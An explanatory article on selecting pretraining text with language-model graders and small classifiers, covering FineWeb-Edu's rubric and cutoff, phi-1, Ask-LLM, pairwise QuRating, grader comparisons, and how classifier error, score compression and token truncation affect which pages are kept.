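# Model-graded quality scores with cutoffs for selecting pretraining data

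## What model-graded filtering is and where it came from

Model-graded filtering is a way to choose text for training a language model. An existing language model scores a sample of web pages, and a much smaller model learns to predict those scores. Developers then run the smaller model over a whole collection of web text and keep only the pages that score well. FineWeb-Edu, the best documented public example, appeared in 2024 and keeps pages with an educational score of at least 3 out of 5.

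The text being filtered is a language model's pretraining corpus. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters (its internal numbers) to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Corpora have grown very large. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a training run of 23.8 trillion tokens and a search for web text that began with 245 billion raw pages.

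### Why developers filter web text

Few organisations have the resources to crawl the web themselves, so many start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has collected snapshots of the public web since 2007. The April 2024 snapshot alone contains 2.7 billion pages, according to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's report on building a 15-trillion-token dataset of the same name from 96 snapshots. Much of the raw material is menus, advertising, keyword lists, gibberish and copies of other pages.

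Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, give the usual reason for removing unnatural text, which is that training on it can harm a model, possibly because people seldom use models for anything that resembles it. They also caution that a filter can remove too much, leaving too little to train on, because developers typically make only one or a few passes through a corpus. They trained two sets of small models that differed only in whether the text had gone through a basic filter, and the models trained on filtered text scored better.

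The harm is less certain than it sounds, though. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared unfiltered Common Crawl text with several filtered versions and found that a one-billion-parameter model had the lowest prediction error when trained on the unfiltered text. Most of the evidence for filtering consists of benchmark scores, which may not improve when prediction error falls.

Hugging Face warns that "high quality" is poorly defined and that people cannot always recognise it by looking at a document. It uses a circular but practical working definition, that text is good if models trained on it do well on tests.

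### Rules and trusted sets

The oldest filters are hand-written rules. To make C4 from a 2019 crawl, Google researchers dropped lines that did not end in a punctuation mark and whole pages that contained a curly bracket or the dummy text "lorem ipsum". For MassiveText, the corpus behind its Gopher model, DeepMind set limits on word count, the presence of common words and repetition.

Such rules are easy to run and inspect, but they are imprecise. Penedo and colleagues found that C4's punctuation rule alone removed about 30% of all tokens, so they left it out even though it brought the largest gain of any single C4 rule on one of their benchmarks. Reflection found that the standard MassiveText-style rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each group of mathematics, code and science pages it had selected for Beam. Rules also let through poor text, since a fluent, well-punctuated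 advertisement passes nearly all of them.

A second family of filters looks for text that resembles a trusted set. The makers of CC-100 trained a simple statistical model on Wikipedia and kept the web text that this model predicted well. For GPT-3, OpenAI instead trained a classifier on Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the general classifier method, which takes a small set of high-quality documents, a large and mostly poor crawl, and the percentage of the crawl to keep. The classifier learns to tell the two sets apart, and the developer keeps the pages that look most like the trusted ones.

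This method requires developers to define quality by example. A developer who wants clear explanations of school subjects must first find a large collection of them, and the classifier will also learn whatever else those documents have in common, such as the tone of an encyclopedia. With a language model that follows instructions, the developer can write the criteria in ordinary words instead.

### The four steps

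The model-graded pipeline runs as follows.

1. A large language model, the grader, reads a sample of pages and gives each one points according to written criteria.
2. The developers train a small, cheap model, the classifier, to predict the grader's points from the text.
3. They run the classifier over the entire corpus, so that every page has a score.
4. They choose a cutoff and drop every page below it.

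For example, the sample might include a beekeeper's blog post that clearly explains why colonies swarm in spring and ends with a plug for a honey shop. The grader might give it 3 out of 5 because it explains something a school might teach but wanders and advertises. The page and its grade then become one of several hundred thousand examples used to train the classifier. The classifier receives an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the page's content, but not the written criteria. Training moves the classifier's output towards the grade.

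In the third step, the classifier scores every document, including the beekeeping post, which might get a 2.7. FineWeb-Edu's pipeline rounds scores to the nearest whole number, so the post counts as a 3 and is kept. A copy of the same post on a site with more advertising around it might score 2.4, round down to 2, and be removed.

The classifier is there to save money. For FineWeb-Edu, the grader scored only 460,000 pages, a tiny part of the corpus, and even the small classifier took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours to score all 15 trillion tokens. The cutoff of 3 removed 92% of the corpus and left 1.3 trillion tokens, nearly all from pages the grader never scored.

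### phi-1: grading code for beginners

The pipeline's first prominent use was on code. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented phi-1, a small Microsoft model that writes short Python functions. They had looked through random samples of the public code that other developers trained on, and thought much of it was poor teaching material. Many files made no sense without other files, or only set parameters and configured windows, and the interesting algorithms were often inside badly documented functions. They reasoned that a person would struggle to learn from this code, and that a language model might too.

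The researchers started with more than 35 million files, containing over 35 billion tokens, from StackOverflow, a question-and-answer site, and the Python part of The Stack, a public collection of code. GPT-4 graded about 100,000 of the files for their "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". The researchers then ran each file through CodeGen, an existing code model, to get an embedding, and trained a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees) to predict the grade from the embedding. The filter kept about 6 billion tokens, roughly one in six. Their description of the filter does not give the cutoff.

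The filter was meant to select code like a few short functions that normalise a vector and compute distances between points, which were given as an example of high educational value. The example of low educational value was the set-up code of a text-editor plugin, about fifteen lines that assign starting values to fields without computing anything.

Gunasekar and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered code and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems. The score on unfiltered code levelled off at 12.19%, even after 96,000 training steps, or about 200 billion tokens. The model trained on filtered code reached 17.68% after 36,000 steps. If each step used the same number of tokens, that is about 75 billion tokens, or around twelve passes through the filtered files. Adding synthetic textbooks written by GPT-3.5 raised the score to 20.12%.

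The model trained on filtered data solved 29 HumanEval problems, against 20 for the model trained on unfiltered data. That is a modest difference on a small test, and the test favors the filter, because HumanEval consists of short, fairly basic functions and GPT-4 had graded the files on how useful they were for learning the basics. Still, it is striking that the filtered model came out ahead at all, since it trained on a sixth of the data, with heavy repetition, and used well under half the computation. The full phi-1 model's much-quoted score of 50.6% is weaker evidence for filtering. That model has 1.3 billion parameters and scored 29% before a final round of training on synthetic exercises.

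### From private use to a public dataset

Within three months Microsoft had extended the technique from code to general web text. For one of the models in *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), its researchers used a filter to select 88 billion tokens from RefinedWeb, a cleaned public crawl. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a corpus of 3.3 trillion tokens that combines synthetic text with web pages filtered by "educational level". The researchers argued that the result of a Premier League match on a given day might be worth learning for a very large model, but that in a small one it takes up capacity they would rather use for reasoning.

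Meta (2024) disclosed in the same spring that Llama 2 had generated the training data for the classifiers that selected text for its successor, Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) later described the method. Meta's researchers gave Llama 2's chat model their quality requirements and asked whether each sampled document met them, a yes-or-no judgement rather than the points that phi-1's successors would use. They then trained DistilRoberta, a compact text model, on the answers and used it to score every document. Meta also experimented with the older approach, using a fast classifier that recognises the sort of text Wikipedia would cite.

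Neither company released its classifiers or its filtered text, so outsiders could not tell how much of either model's performance came from the filter. Hugging Face's team built FineWeb-Edu to fill that gap. They prompted Llama 3 to grade text on its usefulness for teaching up to middle-school level, and published the filtered dataset, the classifier, the prompt and the small models trained for comparison. *propella-1* (2026) credits FineWeb-Edu with pioneering classifiers of this kind. That is fair for openly released web text, although phi-1 had combined a grader, embeddings and a lightweight classifier a year earlier.

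### What the scores measure

Most of the evidence on these filters comes from trial runs. Developers train two or more small models that differ only in their training text, then compare their scores on the same tests. The tests fall into two families, and a filter can raise scores on one family and lower them on the other.

Knowledge benchmarks resemble school and university exams. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, while ARC and OpenBookQA concentrate on school science. Commonsense benchmarks deal with everyday situations. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. In PIQA, it picks which of two ways of doing a household task would work, and in WinoGrande, it picks which of two people or things an ambiguous word refers to.

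Models in trial runs score low, and their scores do not show what leading models can do. Penedo and colleagues used models of 1.71 billion parameters, mostly trained on 28 billion tokens to test individual filters and on 350 billion to confirm results. Even after the longer runs, their models answered between 33 and 37% of MMLU questions correctly, where blind guessing yields 25%. Phi-3-mini, a finished model small enough to run on a phone, reached 69% in the same year. A trial run is useful for comparing two datasets, but it cannot show whether the difference between them persists in a model hundreds of times larger.

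### Current practice

Developers often treat the selection of training text as a trade secret, so outsiders can't count how many use a model-graded filter, but the practice has become common among those who publish their methods. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's researchers describe labelling more than 30 trillion tokens for educational value and other properties, and using the labels to filter and mix their data. The developers of *EngGPT2* (2026) included FineWeb-Edu itself in their corpus instead of doing the labelling themselves.

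The Korean company Upstage followed FineWeb-Edu's 0-to-5 scale for a 102-billion-parameter model, but people rather than a language model supplied the grades for its classifier (*Solar Open Technical Report*, 2026). Upstage also raised the cutoff during training, keeping roughly the top half of the text by educational score in one phase and the top 35% in the next.

Reflection's procedure for Beam, published in November 2026, uses graders twice. One grader scored thousands of sampled pages in each subject area from 0 to 4, and the developers used those scores to decide which hand-written rules to apply. Another labelled several hundred thousand pages "keep" or "drop", and Reflection trained a small classifier on those labels to rank the rest. It had first tried FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which agreed poorly with the company's judgements of quality. With its replacement, Reflection kept the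 top 45% of English web tokens, compared with the 8% that FineWeb-Edu retains, although the two teams had cleaned their text differently before filtering.

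## How a language model grades a page

The classifier learns only to predict the grader's scores, so any quirk in the grading carries over into the finished dataset. FineWeb-Edu's grades came from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter Meta model trained to follow instructions, which was given a prompt about a page long. Other developers have since used different graders and asked them for different kinds of answers.

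### FineWeb-Edu's rubric

The prompt gives the grader an extract from a web page and five criteria, each worth one point. In paraphrase, they are:

1. The extract has some basic information on an educational topic. Advertising and other irrelevant material do not rule it out.
2. It deals with matters relevant to education but does not follow educational standards closely. It may be superficial, disorganised or mixed with other content.
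3. It is fit for educational use, coherent, and introduces key concepts from school curricula, like the opening section of a textbook. It may be incomplete or too complex for grade-school pupils.
4. It is highly useful at a level no higher than grade school, clearly written and nearly free of irrelevant material, like a textbook chapter with exercises and solutions. The concepts are not too advanced.
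5. It is outstanding for teaching at primary or grade school, with detailed reasoning, thorough insight and an easy style. Nothing in it is complex or non-educational.

The grader then justifies its total in up to 100 words and ends with the score in a fixed format that a program can extract. The order matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Putting the score last lets it reflect the justification, which could otherwise only support a score already written.

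The points add up, but the criteria work more like successive levels. The second criterion describes a page with faults, so a well-organised lesson does not literally match it. The grader has to treat that criterion as a level the better page has already passed.

Three invented pages about tides show how this works.

The first is a shop page for tide clocks. It lists prices, delivery times and customer reviews, and mentions that high tides usually come about 12 hours and 25 minutes apart. The fact about tides could earn the first point, since a page can earn that point even if it contains advertising. Without that fact, the page would score 0. It misses the second point because it never discusses tides, even superficially.

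The second is an angler's blog post about a weekend trip. The angler says the tides were large because the Moon was full, starts to explain how the Sun and Moon pull along the same line, recommends a fishing reel, and returns to the explanation three paragraphs later. The post would probably score 2. It misses the third point because it is not coherent, and a teacher would have to rewrite it before using it.

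The third is a lesson for ten-year-olds. It explains step by step how the Moon's gravity raises the sea, then gives five questions with answers. It should score 4. It arguably misses the fifth point because it explains why the sea rises on the side facing the Moon but not why it also rises on the far side. A more generous grader could give it a 5, as the prompt has no test for "outstanding".

The grader almost never gives a 5. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) wanted 100 pages at each score for *Judging Quality Across Languages*, but found only 11 with a 5 among the roughly 450,000 pages that Hugging Face had published with grades.

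### Why the points add up, and why they stop at grade school

Penedo and colleagues tried several prompt formats and found that an additive scale, taken from earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, worked best. They argue that this scale lets the model consider each criterion in turn and build up the score, while the alternative, a single rating, makes it fit the page into one of several predefined levels. This is plausible, but they give no figures for the comparison.

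Single ratings remain in use. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, graded German web pages for educational quality with FineWeb-Edu's additive prompt, but wrote single-rating scales for coherence (1 to 3) and information value (1 to 4). They kept the request for a justification of up to 100 words.

Penedo and colleagues used the grade-school wording to stop the grader from favouring highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers. A model prompted only to grade "educational value" may well give top marks to a dense abstract that would teach most readers very little.

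The prompt's wording can lower the scores of advanced text. Suppose a fourth page contains a physics lecturer's notes, which derive the tidal force and show that it falls with the cube of the distance to the Moon. The notes are accurate, orderly and free of advertising. They can earn the third point, which allows for concepts that are too complex for grade school, but the fourth and fifth points both exclude difficult material. If the grader follows the prompt closely, the notes score 3, the same as a patchy introduction for children. A specialist paper with nothing from a school curriculum might score lower.

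This is one reason for the cutoff of 3, which Hugging Face notes allowed the dataset to keep some high-level pages. Those pages score close to the cutoff, so a slightly low estimate from the classifier can remove them. Raising the cutoff to 4 would remove most of them, regardless of their quality.

Useful text that does not try to teach can also score badly. Aynetdinov and colleagues read samples of FineWeb-Edu at different scores and found that most low-scoring pages were poorly structured or uninformative. A noticeable number, however, contained useful information without presenting it as a lesson, so they added a separate scale for information value.

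### How firm is a 3?

People do not apply the rubric very consistently either. Ali and colleagues gave FineWeb-Edu's prompt to 15 people with backgrounds in computer science, English, physics and mathematics. In a pilot, some partly misunderstood the task despite the written instructions, so the researchers added a training session. Three people then graded each of 511 pages.

At least two of the three trained readers gave the same score on 78.5% of the pages, and all three differed on the rest. Ali and colleagues call this a high level of agreement, and the average spread was small, but on about 14% of the pages the highest and lowest scores were at least three points apart. One reader might give such a page a 1 and another a 4, so it would pass FineWeb-Edu's cutoff on one score and fail on the other. The researchers looked at the pages with the widest gaps and concluded that these pages'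 educational value was a matter of opinion.

Researchers who compared graders with people used Spearman correlation, because they considered the order of the pages more important than the exact scores for picking out good text. The correlation is high when a grader puts pages in nearly the same order as people do, even if all its scores are a point too high. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, ranked the pages best of all the graders they tested but was relatively poor at giving the exact score. A developer who uses such a grader with a fixed cutoff of 3 could therefore keep far more or far less text than intended. Keeping the top tenth of pages instead would largely avoid this problem.

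Whole-number grades also produce ties, because 460,000 pages share only six possible scores. Developers can't use the grades to choose between two pages that both score 3. They can get a finer scale by grading each page several times and averaging the scores. Ali and colleagues took three scores per page from each model. The classifier's decimal output also breaks ties, but only using what the classifier learned from coarse grades.

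### Asking for a yes or a no

A developer can also ask the model for a yes-or-no answer instead of a score on a point scale. In *Large Language Model-guided Document Selection* (2024), Apple researchers Kong, Gunter and Pang asked Llama-2-chat, an earlier Meta model, whether each of two million pages from a filtered crawl was educational and engaging for a college student. The model had to answer only "Yes" or "No", without justification. The researchers showed it only the middle 1,500 tokens of each page and warned it in the prompt that the snippet might begin or end partway through a word.

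Both prompts select for "educational" text, but for different readers. The one that names a college student avoids FineWeb-Edu's penalty for difficulty. Under that prompt, the lecture notes on tides would have a good chance of a yes, and the lesson for ten-year-olds might get a no.

With a yes-or-no question, the grader doesn't have to distinguish a 2 from a 3, but the prompt leaves the cutoff for an acceptable page up to the grader. The largest Llama-2 model answered yes for roughly a quarter of the pages, and Kong and colleagues suggest using the grader's split as a rule of thumb for how much text to keep. The answers don't rank the pages within the accepted quarter, so the ranking comes from the classifier, which gives every page a score between 0 and 1.

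*How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) describes Ask-LLM, a method that ranks passages using the grader's token probabilities. Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Ask-LLM prompts a language model to judge whether a passage contains an informative signal for pretraining a language model, and uses the probability of the token "yes" as the score. The prompt defines an informative passage as one that is well formatted, has some usable knowledge of the world and contains nothing harmful.

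Suppose the grader gives "yes" a probability of 0.94 for the lesson and 0.81 for the lecture notes. The two would tie on a plain yes-or-no answer, but Ask-LLM ranks the lesson higher. The developer sorts all the passages by probability and keeps as many as needed from the top, so there are almost no ties and no need to define what a score of 3 means.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested this on C4 without a separate classifier, so the grader had to read every passage. To limit the compute this required, they used graders from the Flan-T5 family, the smallest of which has 60 million parameters. Models trained on Ask-LLM's selections did better than models trained on all of C4, even when the selection kept only 10% of the passages and repeated them to fill the same training run. The experiment supports grading by question, but it does not separately measure the advantage of using a probability instead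 of whole-number points.

A probability is also a flawed measure of quality because it reflects the model's confidence in its answer rather than how good the page is. A dull page that clearly meets the definition can score as high as an excellent one. If both score about 0.99, their relative order may mean very little.

### Comparing pages in pairs

Pairwise comparison measures the degree of quality more directly. The grader picks the better of two texts, and the developers turn many such choices into a scale. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used this method in *QuRating* for four properties: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. They asked the grader which text had more educational value and listed clear explanations, step-by-step reasoning, and questions with answers as examples, without specifying a school level.

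The grader was GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model. For each property, it compared 250,000 pairs of snippets of up to 512 tokens. Language models sometimes favour a text because of its position, so Wettig and colleagues presented every pair in both orders, collected several answers for each, and averaged them. They treat the average, a number between 0 and 1, as the grader's confidence that one text ranks higher than the other on that property.

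To convert these numbers into ratings they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If text A has rating s(A) and text B has rating s(B), the probability that the grader prefers B is

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(B) − s(A)))

Equal ratings give a probability of 50%. If B's rating is 2 higher, the probability is about 88%, and if it is 4 higher, about 98%. So if the angler's post beats the shop page 88% of the time, and the lesson beats the angler's post equally often, the lesson should beat the shop page about 98% of the time.

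Most pages in a corpus never take part in a comparison. Wettig and colleagues therefore trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the QuRater, to give a rating to a single text. In training, it rates the two texts of a pair separately, and the formula turns the difference into a predicted probability. With p as the grader's confidence in B and P as the prediction, the error for the pair is

−p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P)

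The error is smallest when P equals p. Training adjusts the model to reduce this error over all the pairs. The trained QuRater picked the grader's preferred text in over 93% of the comparisons held back from training.

The ratings have no fixed zero, because adding 10 to all of them would not change the differences between them or the choices those differences predict. A rating of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to other ratings, so the developer has to set the cutoff by rank or by the amount of text needed. The grader doesn't need a standard for what deserves a 3, and exact ties are very rare.

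There is little direct evidence, though, that comparing documents in pairs works better than scoring them one at a time. Wettig and colleagues ranked ten documents by writing style themselves, then had GPT-3.5-turbo either rate each from 1 to 10 or compare all 45 possible pairs. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The comparisons reached 0.79 and the single ratings 0.61. Leaving ties aside, that amounts to about 40 pairs in the right order against 36. The test used only ten documents and one older grader, and it did not involve educational value or an additive rubric. The researchers also cite research finding that people tend to be more consistent when they compare essays than when they mark them one at a time.

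### Edu-QuRating

In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) applied the pairwise method to pages that had already passed FineWeb-Edu's filter. Their organisation, Fab AI, works on AI for education. They wanted to know in what way a page was educational, because a single score doesn't distinguish a page that is engaging but wrong from one that is accurate but badly ordered.

Garrod and colleagues wrote six main comparisons. Three are about the audience: how much prior knowledge the text requires, how well it suits primary pupils, and how well it suits secondary pupils. The others are factual accuracy, engagement and pedagogical structure, which includes clear sequencing and well-chosen examples. They treat the audience scores as labels, because no level of difficulty is best for every reader. The lecture notes on tides could therefore score highly for accuracy and structure and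 have a separate score showing that they are hard, whereas FineWeb-Edu's rubric combines all of this in one total.

Wettig and colleagues had sampled several answers for each pair to estimate the grader's confidence. Garrod and colleagues reduced the number of calls by telling their grader, GPT-4.1-mini, to answer A or B and reading the probabilities of those two tokens directly, much as Ask-LLM does with "yes". They still presented each pair in both orders. In a check on 500 samples, their method needed a twentieth of the calls, and its results differed from the repeated-sampling estimates by less than 0.03 on average.

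The best trained scorer agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 91.7% of held-out comparisons, averaged over the six criteria. This figure measures how well the scorer imitates GPT-4.1-mini, but does not measure whether GPT-4.1-mini's judgments are correct. The factual accuracy criterion needs particular care because GPT-4.1-mini judged short excerpts and was not instructed to look anything up.

None of the six scores correlates strongly with the FineWeb-Edu score. The correlations range from 0.04 for engagement to 0.33 for suitability for secondary pupils, and the six together account for about 23% of the variation in the FineWeb-Edu score. This is probably partly because all the pages had already passed a cutoff of 3, and two measures tend to correlate weakly when one of them hardly varies. Still, pages with similar educational scores evidently differ a good deal in qualities a teacher would care about.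 Garrod and colleagues used three of the scores together to filter the pages further.

### Choosing the grader

Two models can give the same page different scores, even with the same prompt. Hugging Face compared Llama 3, Mixtral 8x7B, Mixtral 8x22B and a jury that combined the scores of all three. It chose Llama 3 alone, which it found the most reliable.

In a later, larger comparison, Nvidia researchers Su, Kong and colleagues (2024, *Nemotron-CC*) had Mixtral 8x22B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B score the same 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, and trained a classifier of FineWeb-Edu's design on each set of scores. The two classifiers marked 9% and 14% of tokens as high quality, compared with 8% for FineWeb-Edu's own. In a crawl of 10 trillion tokens, the difference between 8% and 14% would be 600 billion tokens, enough to change how often a developer has to repeat text.

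Su and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each selection, for a trillion tokens.

| Grader behind the classifier | Tokens marked high quality | MMLU | Average of nine other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (FineWeb-Edu) | 8% | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 9% | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 14% | 54.9 | 58.0 |

Llama 3 does better overall, in line with Hugging Face's experience, but the margins are small. Nemotron's lower average comes from one test of social situations, where its model scored about 12 points below the other two. On the remaining eight tests, it scored slightly higher than the Llama 3 version. The Nemotron classifier therefore selected much more text with little or no clear loss of quality. Licensing also influenced the choice. Su and colleagues left FineWeb-Edu's classifier out of their final dataset because it was trained on grades from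 Llama 3, which has its own licence terms.

A language model can be too weak to grade pages well. Kong and colleagues repeated their procedure with three sizes of Llama-2-chat as the grader and trained one-billion-parameter models on the resulting data. The model trained on unfiltered text averaged 48.6 across nine tests. The average was 51.4 with the 70-billion-parameter grader, 50.4 with the 13-billion one, and 48.1 with the 7-billion one, which had output "yes" for about 98% of the pages. Giving the smallest grader five examples labelled by the largest improved the results.

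The larger grader was also less sensitive to how the prompt was worded. Across three versions of the prompt, the averages ranged from 51.0 to 51.4 with the 70-billion-parameter grader and from 49.9 to 50.9 with the 13-billion-parameter one.

This seems to contradict an earlier finding by Sachdeva and colleagues that even their 60-million-parameter grader selected better text than most of the other methods they tried. The difference may come from the scoring method. A grader that outputs "yes" for nearly every page is useless if the developer records only its answers, but the probabilities it assigns to "yes" could still rank better pages above worse ones. The two teams used different models, prompts and text, so this explanation is a guess.

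Above a certain size, a model's general ability is an uncertain guide to how well it grades pages. Aynetdinov and colleagues chose Llama-3.3-70B over Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, partly because it averaged 71 on five general benchmarks, most of them in German, while the other two averaged 58. They also preferred the spread of scores it gave. But in Ali and colleagues' test, Gemma-3-27B came closest to the human ranking, ahead of Llama-3.3-70B. Only the smallest grader in that test, with 3 billion parameters, was far behind the rest. Comparing a model's grades with human grades on a few hundred pages, as Ali and colleagues did, is a more direct check than a benchmark average.

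Comparing graders only with one another is riskier, because models that learned from similar text can easily share the same mistakes. In *M-GATE* (2026), a study of how well language models write in many languages, three models and three people scored the same 300 items. The models gave identical scores 59% of the time and were within one point of each other on 92% of items, compared with 51% and 79% for the people. The models' average score correlated with the people's at 0.78, which is good but well short of complete agreement. The graders were judging text written by models, so the percentages may not carry over to web pages.

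## How the grades are passed on to a small classifier

Grading an entire web corpus with a large model is too expensive for almost any developer. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted to extract the elementary-school material from FineWeb-Edu. They estimated that labelling every document with Gemini Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, would cost about $46 million. FineWeb-Edu is the 8% of FineWeb that passed the filter, so labelling all of FineWeb at the same rate per token would cost more than $500 million. They based their prompt on American curriculum standards. A shorter prompt might cost much less, but still far more than running a classifier.

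Scoring with FineWeb-Edu's classifier took 6,000 H100-hours, which would cost about 18,000 dollars at an assumed rent of 3 dollars per hour. The classifier has about 100 million parameters, according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu* (2024), while the grader has 70 billion. It also calculates only a single number, whereas the grader writes out a justification. Scoring took much less computing than the trial runs for Penedo and colleagues' two datasets, which used an estimated 80,000 GPU-hours.

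### Fitting the classifier to the grades

The 460,000 graded pages all came from one early 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. Penedo and colleagues trained the classifier on 410,000 of them and held back 50,000 to check the result.

They started from Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, an existing model that turns a text into an embedding. They froze it, which means that training left its parameters unchanged, and put a linear regression on top. If the embedding of a page consists of the numbers e₁ to e_d, the classifier's raw output is

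ŷ = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_d e_d + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. A large positive weight means that pages with a high value in that position tend to get high grades. Linear regression ordinarily looks for the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible:

(1/N) × Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is Llama 3's grade for page i and N is the number of pages. Because of the square, an output that is two points off counts four times as much as one that is one point off. The team trained for 20 passes through the 410,000 grades and kept the version that did best on the held-out pages.

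The published code then limits the output to the range from 0 to 5 and rounds it:

score = round(min(5, max(0, ŷ)))

FineWeb-Edu keeps a page if this score is at least 3. The score is the raw output rounded to the nearest whole number, so a page needs a raw output above 2.5. The difference is easy to overlook because the code returns both numbers. A developer who keeps only pages with a raw output of at least 3 will get a smaller, more strictly filtered dataset than FineWeb-Edu, and it will leave out the beekeeper's post, whose raw output was 2.7.

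### What an F1 of 82% means

Penedo and colleagues report that the classifier reached an F1 score of 82% at the cutoff. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the pages kept by the classifier that the grader would also have kept. Recall is the share of the grader's keepers that the classifier finds. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is closer to the lower of precision and recall. For example, a filter with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of only 18%.

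The following counts, for 1,000 pages, are invented:

| Invented counts | Classifier keeps | Classifier drops |
|---|---|---|
| Grader gives 3 or more | 78 | 22 |
| Grader gives less than 3 | 12 | 888 |

The classifier keeps 90 pages, and the grader would also keep 78 of them, so precision is 87%. The grader would keep 100 pages in total, so recall is 78%. F1 is 82%. F1 does not count the 888 pages that both models reject, which is useful when most pages are poor. A classifier that rejected every page would match the grader on 900 of the 1,000 pages, so its accuracy would be 90% even though its recall would be zero.

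The real counts are less flattering. Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, the page that documents the published model, sets out the grades and the rounded outputs for 46,867 held-out pages. At the cutoff of 3 they add up as follows:

| Real counts | Classifier keeps | Classifier drops |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 gave 3 or more | 2,679 | 1,660 |
| Llama 3 gave less than 3 | 834 | 41,694 |

For "keep", precision is 76%, recall is 62%, and F1 is 68% rather than 82%. The most likely explanation is that the 82% is an average of the F1 scores for "keep" and "drop". The F1 for "drop" is 97%, because pages to drop are easier to classify when Llama 3 put nine in ten below the cutoff. The average of the two scores is just under 83%. Hugging Face does not say how it calculated the figure, so this is an inference.

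If these pages are typical of the corpus, about a quarter of the pages in FineWeb-Edu would have failed if Llama 3 had graded them, and the classifier dropped nearly four in ten of the pages that Llama 3 would have passed. Most of the mistakes are off by only one grade, though. Of the 834 pages wrongly kept, 757 had a grade of 2 and came out as a 3, and of the 1,660 wrongly dropped, 1,473 had a grade of 3 and came out as a 2. Hugging Face attributes most of the error to noise in the grades, which is plausible given how often trained people disagree about the same page. When Llama 3 happens to give a 2 to one page and a 3 to another much like it, no classifier can be expected to predict which page got the higher grade.

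The 82% F1 measures how well the classifier reproduces Llama 3's grades. The test involved no human judges and no model trained on the pages in question. Penedo and colleagues treat Llama 3's grades as the truth and take the 82% as a sign that the classifier is good at picking out high-quality educational content, which the test does not show. The figure may also be a little optimistic, because they had already used the held-out pages to choose the final version of the classifier, and those pages came from the same snapshot as the training pages. The classifier went on to score 96 snapshots, some from as far back as 2013.

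### Why high grades get lost

The same counts can be sorted by the grade that Llama 3 gave.

| Llama 3's grade | Pages | Average rounded output | Share kept at a cutoff of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,694 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 26,512 | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 10,322 | 1.8 | 7% |
| 3 | 3,407 | 2.6 | 55% |
| 4 | 807 | 3.2 | 87% |
| 5 | 125 | 3.0 | 86% |

The classifier's scores cover a much narrower range than the grades. A page graded 3 has only slightly better than even odds of staying in the dataset. Pages graded 5 score slightly lower on average than pages graded 4, and the classifier gave a 5 to only one of the 125 pages graded 5.

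The classifier's outputs are squeezed towards the middle because it is trained to minimize squared error. Suppose that 100 pages have nearly identical embeddings, and that Llama 3 gave 65 of them a 2, 28 a 3 and 7 a 4. The classifier has to give them all about the same output, and their average, 2.42, minimizes the squared error. All 100 pages then fall below the cutoff, including the 35 whose Llama 3 grades would have passed it. An output near 5 would require a group of similar pages that nearly all had a 5, but only one page in 375 has that grade, so the classifier has very few examples to learn from.

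The classifier is therefore least reliable at the top of the scale. At a cutoff of 4, it would keep about 1% of the held-out pages and miss two-thirds of those that Llama 3 gave a 4 or a 5. Hugging Face recommends a cutoff of 3 and warns that text may get the classifier's higher scores merely by looking academic.

The problem also occurs with code. Hugging Face built its *Python-Edu Scorer* by applying the same recipe to Python files that Llama 3 had graded from 1 to 5. Of 49,146 test files, 118 had the top grade, and the scorer identified 8% of those 118.

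Developers can collect extra examples of the rare grades, or give them more weight in training. They can also set the cutoff by rank, because squeezing the outputs together does not change their order. A cutoff by rank does not help where the order is wrong, as it seems to be between the 4s and 5s.

### Pages longer than 512 tokens

The embedding model takes at most 512 tokens, about 380 English words, and Hugging Face's sample code cuts off the rest. The classifier therefore never processed many of the 15 trillion tokens in the pages it scored. If a long lecture begins with course dates and room numbers, for example, it is scored only on that opening. NVIDIA's *nemocurator fineweb mixtral edu classifier*, trained on the same pages with Mixtral's grades, has the same limit.

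One remedy is to split the page into consecutive chunks of up to 512 tokens, score each, and combine the results. Suppose the lecture has five chunks, with raw outputs of 1.4, 3.2, 3.4, 3.1 and 1.9. It fails on its first chunk alone, but passes on the average of 2.6 and more comfortably on the highest score of 3.4. Using the highest score risks letting one good paragraph get a long page of rubbish into the dataset. Averaging is safer but penalises a good article with a long comment section under it.

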